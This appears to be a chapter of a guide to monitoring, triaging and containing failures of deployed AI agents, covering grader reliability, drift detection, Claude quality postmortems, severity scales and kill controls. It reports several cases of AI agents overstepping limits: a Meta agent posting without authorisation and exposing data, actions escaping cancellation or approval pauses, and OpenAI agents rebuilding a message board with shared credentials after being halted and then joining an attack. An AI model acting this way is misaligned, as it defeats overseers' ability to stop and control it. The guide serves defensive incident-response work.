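A model grader can agree with people almost as often as they agree with each other, but this depends on the model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI models, compared a model grader with six people in judging whether responses broke particular rules. The grader agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. Another grader, GPT-5.4, scored only 0.60.

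These percentages can mislead when failures are rare. *DART* (2026) compared a grader with human consensus on 200 cases of possible harm. The grader was right in 82.5% of them and found 80.4% of the harmful ones. The published figures imply that 102 cases were harmful and that the grader wrongly flagged 15 of the other 98.

Suppose the retailer grades 400 conversations a day with the same error rates. At a 2% failure rate, the sample contains 8 failures and 392 sound conversations. The grader would catch about 6 of the failures and flag about 60 of the sound conversations, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Judging a refund is probably easier than judging harm, so the retailer's grader may do much better. But the retailer can only find out by having people label a sample of its ordinary traffic, including conversations that the grader passed.

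Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people assessed legal reasoning about human-rights cases and almost always agreed on which steps it contained. The three model graders agreed with one another but not with the people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking a majority of five votes from one small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The votes tended to be wrong on the same items. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

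Graders are also sensitive to details that should not matter. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, one of the stronger models changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Padding an answer with harmless generic text had a similar effect. A team comparing old and new versions side by side should therefore grade each pair in both orders.

### When the grader itself changes

The grader usually also runs on a provider's model, so an unannounced update to that model can change the quality score even when the product hasn't changed. A team might then roll back a release that works well, or wrongly attribute a real decline in quality to the grader.

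*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a set of anchors, fixed examples that people have already scored. The current grader re-scores them at regular intervals. The examples and the human scores never change, so if the gap between the human scores and the grader's scores changes, the grader must have changed.

Li tested this on two public datasets of human-rated text. In one experiment, switching the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five ordinary items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty ordinary items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

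In a harder experiment, a stricter grading prompt lowered the scores, just as a decline in the product would. On the first dataset, Li's method attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs, but in half of those runs Li had also made the product worse. The method is designed to identify the grader as the cause whenever both alarms go off close together, because the team can no longer trust the product's scores. The team still has to repair the grader and measure the product again before declaring it healthy.

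### How many conversations to grade

At the retailer, the failure rate across all conversations rises only from 2% to 2.384%. The standard approximation for the number of conversations to grade in each period, before and after the release, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The retailer's figures give 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0233) ÷ 0.00384², or about 23,000 conversations in each period. At 400 conversations a day, collecting the later sample alone takes 57 days, and the retailer loses about $410,000 in that time.

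Within the affected slice, the failure rate jumps from 2% to 50%. By the same formula, detecting this jump takes about ten conversations from before it and ten from after. The slice makes up 0.8% of traffic, so a random sample of 400 conversations a day includes about three from the slice, and collecting ten takes roughly three days. A team can pick out these conversations using version tags and other recorded properties.

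The formula is too optimistic at such small numbers because it assumes that failure counts follow a bell curve, while ten conversations at a 2% failure rate contain only 0.2 failures on average. Fisher's exact test instead counts the ways in which the observed failures could have been divided between the two periods. Suppose none of ten conversations failed before the release and five of ten failed after it. If those five failures were scattered at random over all twenty conversations, the probability that they would all land in the later ten is 252 ÷ 15,504, or 1.6%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives 3.3%, which is below the 5% limit, whereas four failures would give 8.7%.

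With ten conversations on each side, the exact test detects the retailer's fault only about 54% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 14 on each side, which takes a little over four days of random sampling. The slice contains 320 conversations a day, so the team could collect 14 in about an hour by sampling from it directly.

An inaccurate grader widens the gap in sample size between the two approaches. With the error rates from *DART*, the overall comparison would need about 350,000 conversations on each side, while the comparison within the slice would need only about 32. Li found the same pattern in a simulation, where monitors that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any sampling rate tried.

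The retailer could also grade every conversation. Li's stronger grader cost about 0.16 cents for a 600-token item. The retailer's conversations are more than ten times as long, so we can reasonably assume two cents each, or $800 a day for all 40,000. A perfect grader would then gather 23,000 results in about 14 hours. Grading them all would cost much less than the double refunds, but $800 a day is a lot to spend on a fault that two simple rules would catch.

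### False alarms from many slices

The calculation for the slice assumes that the retailer knows where to look. In practice it would have to test many slices, one for each prompt version, server pool, language, product category and range of conversation lengths. If it tests 200 slices at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it should expect about ten false alarms and is almost certain to get at least one.

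One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.025% for each slice. By the formula, the affected slice would then need about 24 conversations on each side instead of ten, and somewhat more with an exact test. The number is this small because the fault is so severe there. For a milder fault, it may take less grading to treat the first alarm as provisional and grade a fresh sample from that slice. Only about one in twenty false alarms would recur in a second test at the same 5% level. The second sample has to be new because re-testing the conversations that raised the alarm would only repeat the coincidence.

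Repeated testing over time creates the same problem. Li describes a common practice of re-running an ordinary 5% test every time a new score arrives. On data in which nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

Li's alternative treats the evidence as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each new score, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the team checks, so the team can watch continuously and raise an alarm when the stake passes a limit fixed in advance. Li's monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 60 runs.

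### Two declines in the quality of Claude

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when its Claude models or products got worse and users noticed before the company found the cause.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Degraded replies from Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters; syntax errors in code |
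| Faulty token selection | 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | Likely words sometimes dropped |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Poorer coding |

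#### August and September 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, the same share as the retailer's faulty slice, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

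The misrouting affected users unevenly because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual. Two more faults began in late August. Symptoms differed by fault and by platform, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

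Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. The evaluations were also noisy and did not run continuously on the production systems, where the routing fault was. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

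The token-selection fault was especially hard to find. A workaround from December 2024 had masked it, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

User reports revealed the problem. They began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month as the reports grew more frequent. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. The earliest entry in Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, and mentions an incident opened the week before. The full account followed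 on 17 September.

Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and replaced the approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one. It also added a pre-release test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously in production and to build better tools for investigating user feedback.

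#### March and April 2026

The second decline came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected two related products. In the first, the company deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning had made the screen appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much faster replies at medium effort. The company considered this a good trade, but many users disagreed.

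The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated experiment on internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

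The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, at most 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop of that size is easy to miss. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall in pass rate from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 separate tasks per version, though comparing the versions task by task would take fewer.

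Users again supplied the evidence, through a feedback command and reproducible examples they posted online. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic gives. Users could measure from their own logs a decline that the company's evaluations had not initially reproduced.

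Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run broad evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to test the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might reduce intelligence longer trial periods and release them gradually. It also plans to improve its automated code reviewer. When Anthropic had both models re-examine the faulty code with enough surrounding context, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

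Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but did not publish its explanation until 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. The delay angered many users. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said "a month to get this out is crummy".

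Anthropic rejected the criticism that it had not been open, saying that it had fully documented the causes. It had announced the lower effort setting inside the product, but the criticism is stronger for the deletion bug, which no user could have found in a list of changes. A company can say publicly that it is investigating a rise in complaints before it can explain the cause.

### The state of monitoring elsewhere

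Few companies publish accounts this detailed, so it is hard to know how well others monitor their systems. The broadest survey is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 for federal agencies, outside experts and members of NIST's AI consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three events add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

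Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure maintain its service? |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? |
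| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? |

The double refunds are a functionality failure, and the gaps listed in that category are familiar. Teams lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when performance has fallen too far. Correct answers for checking live output are often late, expensive or unavailable, and gradual decline is hard to detect. In operational monitoring, records are scattered across many systems. Human factors drew a larger share of comments in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

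Other problems affect every category. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, deployers can't see inside the models they use, and companies have little incentive to share information about incidents. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, and it requires money and expert time. The report records informed opinion and does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or which methods work best.

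Participants also asked who should monitor and who should act on the results, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. One attendee said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

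## Triage: deciding what it is, how urgent it is and who handles it

Triage means deciding whether an alert or complaint reflects a real failure and, if so, what kind of failure it is, how urgent it is and who handles it. Suppose that at 9:10 on a Thursday, a rule at the invented retailer flags two $45 refunds on order 5518. The engineer on duty works through eight steps.

| Time | Step | At the retailer |
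|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Take in the report | Log the source, the time, the conversation identifier and the exact wording |
| 9:13 | Save the evidence | Suspend deletion of traces, manifests and customer notes; copy this conversation |
| 9:20 | Check that the failure is real | The payment company lists p-901 and p-902, but the customer returned one item |
| 9:30 | Compare its start with recent changes | The earliest duplicate dates from Wednesday at 14:20; release m-58 went live at 14:00 |
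| 9:40 | Classify it | Unwanted action; compromise not yet excluded |
| 9:45 | Set severity | Act within two hours |
| 9:47 | Name one person in charge | The engineer on duty, until someone takes over by name |
| 9:50 | Set the time of the next decision | 10:30: switch off automatic refunds unless someone has found a narrower remedy |

Responders save evidence early because a restart or repair can overwrite it. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies, including the state of any search database, before containment. Microsoft's rule is to stop the harm first, but the two conflict only when copying is slow. Suspending deletion takes a minute, but an engineer who sees people at risk of injury should stop the system at once, even if some evidence may be lost.

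One clean re-run proves little, so the engineer should compare the trace with something outside the agent, such as the payment company's records. To judge a disputed answer, the engineer needs the document the model received and someone who knows the subject.

A failure starts with the earliest affected conversation, which may be days before the first alert, so the engineer has to find that conversation before looking at the list of changes. The list should include changes the deployer didn't make, such as a provider's model update. If a release went out 20 minutes before the first affected conversation, there is strong reason to suspect it and good reason to consider withdrawing it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

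The last step needs a default action as well as a deadline. At $300 an hour, the retailer can afford to wait 40 minutes for better information. If none has arrived by 10:30, the person in charge switches off automatic refunds.

### What kind of failure it is

Classification matters mainly because it determines who gets the case.

| Kind | Early sign | Who handles it first |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in quality after a change | Scores fall for one version | The team that made the change |
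| Wrong or harmful output | The text contradicts its source or breaks a policy | The product's owner, with a subject expert |
| Unwanted action | An outside record shows an action nobody wanted | The tool's owner, with the agent's engineers |
| Compromise | A message or document contains planted instructions | The security team |
| Outage or runaway cost | Errors, delays or spending climb | The operations team |

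Because the kinds of failure overlap, the retailer's security team should also stay informed about the duplicate refunds until someone has read the inputs and found no planted instructions.

Published lists of incident types tend to focus on attacks. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, tells responders to first classify an incident as data exposure, prompt injection, abuse of an agent or its tools, an output-handling exploit, or a supply-chain problem. The double refunds loosely fit abuse of an agent or its tools, but a wrong answer about the returns deadline doesn't fit any of the categories.

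### A severity scale from five questions

Severity determines how many people respond and how quickly. A deployer can use a workable scale that starts with the harm. An inconvenience or an easily repaid loss scores one point, a serious loss of money or privacy scores two, and injury or anything comparably grave scores three. The scale adds one point if the failure affects more than 100 people, one if it is still happening, one if the harm is impossible to reverse, and one if the system has the authority to do something worse. If it is unknown whether one of these conditions is true, it counts as true until someone finds out.

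An incident with a total of one or two can wait until the next working day. A total of three or four requires action within two hours, and five or more requires immediate action. Any grave harm also requires immediate action, whatever the total.

Two cases show that what a failure is, how urgent it is and who should handle it are separate questions. In the first, which is invented, a pharmacy's chatbot tells three parents to give a child twice the correct dose of a painkiller. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes the second, which is real. An engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer to the company forum without authorisation. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access sensitive company and user data.

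| Question | Double refunds | Wrong dose | Meta's data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Repayable loss: 1 | Possible injury: 3 | Loss of privacy: 2 |
| More than 100 people? | 160 refunds a day: 1 | Unknown: 1 | Unknown: 1 |
| Still happening? | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 | Yes, until staff closed the access: 1 |
| Impossible to reverse? | No: 0 | Yes: 1 | Yes, if anyone copied the data: 1 |
| Authority to do worse? | Refunds up to $100, emails, notes: 1 | Only writes text: 0 | Could post again without approval: 1 |
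| Total | 4: within two hours | 6: immediately | 6: immediately |

Three wrong doses are more urgent than 160 wrong refunds a day because they can do more harm. Microsoft makes the same point by comparing inaccurate medical information with inaccurate trivia. If a quiz app gave three wrong answers and was known to have given no others, the failure would score at most two points, one for the harm and one if it was still happening.

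Meta rated its incident Sev 1, the second-highest of its levels, although a spokesperson said no user data had been misused. That rating makes sense only if severity includes what people could have done with the access. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends rating AI incidents the same way, by what the model could reach as well as what it did.

A responder who doubts that the retailer will ever recover the money from the double refunds would add a point, which would make the case immediate. The weights are judgements, and a team should test them on its own past incidents before relying on them. A scale can also fail by giving nearly all incidents similar ratings. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents fell into the two lowest levels, so weighting them by severity revealed little.

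### Where published scales disagree

The most widely cited scheme for companies is in the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The guide is written for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. As Meghnagi and colleagues describe its method, a team rates five kinds of impact from 1 to 4: AI performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and repair effort. The highest rating becomes the incident's severity, so that four mild ratings don't dilute a critical one. None of the five categories covers injury to a person, so a pharmacy would have to assess that separately.

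*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases.

| Scheme | Number affected | Still happening | Reversibility | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Comes later, in scoping | Yes | No | Yes, as "broad permissions" |
| OWASP | No separate rating | No separate rating | Partly, as repair effort | No separate rating |
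| Gomez and colleagues | Part of severity | Part of severity and reversibility | A criterion of its own | Only if developers lose control |

Governments and deployers differ most clearly in how they should treat a system's authority to act. Gomez and colleagues considered the system's autonomy and left it out because it is not enough by itself to justify escalation. That is reasonable for governments deciding whether to coordinate, but a deployer deciding whom to wake needs to know what the agent could do in the next hour. Authority should still carry little weight, because otherwise every spelling mistake by the refund agent would be treated as urgent.

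The schemes also differ in how they treat repeated small incidents. A single $45 refund is trivial, so someone who rates each refund separately will never raise an alarm. Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents that share a root cause and rate the group, as EU rules already require of financial firms. In their example, users of the chatbot Grok's image generator made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. They estimate that each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. In their own stress test, however, the same case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The scale had no descriptions that fitted distress or loss of dignity, and no way to combine ratings across categories. A rule that takes the highest rating, like OWASP's, doesn't combine them either.

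Gomez and colleagues also point out that existing scales ignore who is affected. A chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. A deployer can allow for this by judging the harm to the most vulnerable person likely to use the product.

Researchers who compare incidents afterwards can rate them in more detail. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each kind of harm from 0 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. That makes 30 ratings per incident, which is too many for an engineer with five minutes to triage it.

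Companies also disagree about whether a severity rating may change. Under GitLab's *Security Incident Severity and Priority Matrix*, staff set the severity during initial triage and cannot adjust it afterwards. A fixed rating prevents drawn-out arguments over the rating and keeps records comparable, but it suits language-model failures badly because the number of people affected is often unknown for the first few hours. The retailer could keep the first rating in the record and add dated revisions. None of these ratings determines whether the law requires a report, since statutes set their own thresholds.

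### Who declares the incident, and who runs it

Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that no one responds if nobody has decided in advance which of them leads. In Microsoft's records, Chen and colleagues found that many generative-AI incidents had to move from one team to another, which they attribute to how often people rather than monitors report them. Generative-AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as incidents in other cloud services, and reassignment is one possible reason.

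The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a role table as a starting point. In the table, the accountable person has the final say and the responsible person does the work.

| Activity | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | | Legal, communications |
| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
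| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
| Communicate externally | Legal | Communications | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the review | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal, communications | |

The first row has a practical gap because the incident commander has the final say on declaring an incident, but a company usually appoints a commander only after someone has declared one. The retailer can close this gap by giving whoever is on duty standing authority to declare an incident and to act as commander until a named person takes over. It should also agree with its lawyers beforehand on when an engineer may take the agent offline without contacting them first. The coalition tells users to adapt the table, and the retailer would need to add its payments and customer-support teams.

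The framework's playbook template has six parts. A playbook is a set of instructions for one type of incident, written before it happens. Filled in for the double refunds, it might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident type | The agent pays more than one refund for one return |
| Detection | Rule on equal refunds close together; nightly match with the payment company |
| Triage and severity | Confirm both payment numbers; count the affected orders; start at 4 points; tell the payments team |
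| Containment steps | Switch off automatic refunds |
| Eradication and recovery | Withdraw the faulty version; correct payments and customer notes |
| Communication plan | Approved message for customers who received two payments |

None of the coalition's six sample playbooks is of this sort. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on an agent's memory, tampering with retrieved documents, and the theft of cloud credentials. The executive summary lists declining accuracy, harmful output and bias among the types of AI incident, and recommends playbooks for bias and drift. But in the triage step, staff are to confirm that they have a security incident and then classify it by category of attack.

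As written, the sample prompt-injection playbook scans the inputs for known attack patterns and, if it finds none, ends without alerting anyone. The retailer's duplicates would therefore trigger no alert, since no attacker caused them. A team can fix this by changing the workflow to pass such cases to whoever handles ordinary malfunctions.

In the samples, severity also means a rating for a type of incident rather than a single case. The data-poisoning playbook, for example, has a severity of 75 and a priority of 2, both set when the playbook was written. Such numbers can sort a queue automatically, but they can't replace the five questions about the case at hand.

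### The alert load

The retailer's refund rules are precise, but many failures can't be checked against a precise rule, so a team depends on a monitor that scores every conversation. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the day's 160 wrong refunds and wrongly flags 1% of the other 39,840 conversations.

- Real alerts: 0.90 × 160 = 144
- False alerts: 0.01 × 39,840 ≈ 398

That makes about 542 alerts, of which 27% are real. At four minutes each, they take 36 hours to review, or the full working day of four or five people.

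A second filter that keeps 95% of the real alerts and removes 90% of the false ones would leave about 137 real and 40 false alerts a day. Of those, 77% would be real, and reviewing them all would take just under 12 hours. The filter would discard about seven real cases a day, together worth $324, and save about 24 hours of work, so it would pay for itself if an hour of review costs more than about $13. If the alerts concerned wrong doses of medicine, losing seven real cases a day would be unacceptable no matter how much review cost.

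The gain depends on the second filter making different mistakes from the first. If the second filter removed only half of the false alerts, 336 alerts would remain, 41% of them real, and reviewing them would take 22 hours. Because model graders tend to make the same mistakes, a check against the payment company's records is a safer second filter than another grader. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect balancing sensitivity against workload to become harder as systems grow.

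Responders can declare an incident without reading all 542 alerts. On a day without the fault, the monitor would raise about 400, all of them false. If conversations are independent, the daily count should rarely differ from 400 by more than 40, so a count of 542 is evidence of an incident.

Grouping the alerts is faster still. The 320 long refund conversations under the new release would produce about 146 alerts, nearly all real, compared with one alert per hundred other conversations. Reading ten of these alerts would take 40 minutes and settle the question. The hard part is choosing the right group, but the version manifest and the comparison with recent changes both point to this one.

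### How triage goes wrong

A growing number of cases labelled "other" is one sign that the triage categories aren't working. Microsoft warns that triage defaults to this label when no category fits, and that the signal is then lost. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". A team can track the share of cases with this label, read them together each month, and create a new category when several look alike.

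Staff also dismiss reports of real faults as normal variation, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. Comparing the number of reports with the usual number is more reliable than judging by impression. If the retailer normally receives three complaints about refunds a day, chance alone would produce nine or more on only about 0.4% of days, or once or twice a year. Nine complaints in a day therefore justify opening a few traces, though they don't prove a fault. The team should keep dismissed reports searchable, because later reports may help explain them. If staff often have to reopen closed reports, the team is dismissing too readily.

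Sometimes everyone agrees that the failure is real, but nobody feels they have the authority to declare an incident. The records then show a long gap between confirmation and declaration, during which people message each other to ask who is responsible. The problem is worst for near misses, because no harm has occurred to force a decision. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Microsoft recommends raising the alarm early because a late escalation can do far more damage than a needless one.

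Reviewers who approve by habit are harder to spot, because their queue shows no sign of a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop looking closely at them. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can decline unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

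The best measurements come from programming. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues consider habit the better explanation because people who approved more also tended to comment less.

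Triage staff probably face a similar pull, but toward dismissing alerts. When 73% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one without reading it is right 73% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of identical decisions, and showing reviewers the trends in their own decisions next to the defects that later emerged. The retailer could also slip known duplicates from test orders into the queue. A reviewer who dismisses three in ten of these is probably dismissing real duplicates at a similar rate.

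## Stopping further harm, by hand or automatically

Containment means stopping further harm before anyone knows the cause. The person in charge at the invented retailer will switch off automatic refunds at 10:30 on Thursday unless someone finds a narrower remedy first. How narrow the remedy can be depends on which controls the company had already built.

Many systems lack such controls. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases involving agents where a stop would have been possible, the technical means were usually what was missing. Controls can also be too coarse. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

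### From the narrowest measure to the widest

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the team has already built and tested the control.

| Measure | Takes effect in | What it breaks | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain inputs | Minutes | Harmless requests that resemble the blocked ones | Blocked messages, if the filter doesn't log them |
| Remove one tool | Seconds | Every task that needs the tool | Results of calls already under way |
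| Make access read-only | Minutes | All changes, including customer notes | Notes the agent had not yet saved |
| Require human approval | Minutes, if a queue exists | Speed; staff time | The agent's original request, if a reviewer edits it |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds, or until a token expires | Everything else that uses the same account | Records that responders can reach only through that account |
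| Switch to an earlier version or another model | Minutes to hours | Recent features and repairs | The faulty version's running state |
| Turn the feature off | Seconds to minutes | The whole service | Anything held only in memory or temporary files |

Blocking inputs works best against a known attack. Microsoft considers block lists necessary in the first hours but a losing strategy in the long run, because attackers adapt. Block lists would not help with the double refunds, which begin with ordinary requests.

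To remove a tool, the team has to disable it in the service that carries out the calls. Deleting it from the prompt may not affect conversations already under way, and an instruction not to use it works only if the model complies. The agent also needs an alternative to offer, such as a refund processed by a staff member, or it may keep promising refunds it can't issue.

Human approval lets refunds continue, but reviewers must be able to see earlier refunds on the same order. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also suggests a dry-run mode, in which the agent proposes actions that are not carried out. This gives responders new evidence of what the agent would have done.

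Revoking credentials is the strongest of the narrower measures against a compromise, because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. But if the retailer's refund and email tools share an account, revoking that account's credentials stops both.

Switching models helps only if the model is at fault. The retailer's harness drops the first refund's result before the next call, so another model would receive the same incomplete input. Going back to the release before m-58 is better, provided that release did not have the fault.

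If the team turns the whole feature off, customers still need service, so AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to keep fallback systems and staff ready. Its *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns against storing the emergency instructions on systems the team may have to shut down.

### Why stopping an agent can do damage

An agent that stops between two actions can leave a task half done. For example, it may have paid a refund but not yet written the customer note, so the next conversation starts with no sign of the payment. Emails may still be waiting in a queue, and helper agents it started may still be running.

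The stop command may also fail to stop the action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, using scripted tools and no language model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the framework had reported it cancelled. Five can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, a second action requested at the same moment went ahead during the pause, so a reviewer who rejected it was too late.

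Khan then ran four live models on three tasks chosen to provoke this failure, and an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The failure is probably rarer in ordinary use. On a separate customer-service benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o requested several at once in 9 of 52 batches that needed approval.

Resuming a paused agent can also cause harm. LangGraph, one of the frameworks, restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so an action completed before the pause can happen again. A responder who paused and resumed the retailer's agent could therefore cause it to issue the same refund twice.

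Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause, blocks those from cancelled runs and detects repeats. No action escaped when the same 1,200 runs used the gate, which added about a millisecond to each change. The gate controls only the actions sent through it, so a single tool connected directly to the payment company would bypass it.

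#### When other agents have already used the bad output

Stopping the faulty agent is not enough if other agents have read its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home. A planning agent issued a schedule with a wrong entry, and an assistant that read the schedule began sending wrong commands to a lamp. A third agent, which never read the schedule, controlled other devices.

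When the alert came late, blocking the schedule prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands still to come. Blocking all device commands prevented all 13 but also stopped the third agent's 10 correct ones. The researchers' own system, which tracks what each agent has read, withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. This prevented the 13 wrong commands and let the 10 correct ones through. The assistant still gave users answers based on the bad schedule, because the researchers had chosen not to protect replies.

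Zhan and colleagues also describe a case in which stopping the agents worked only briefly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

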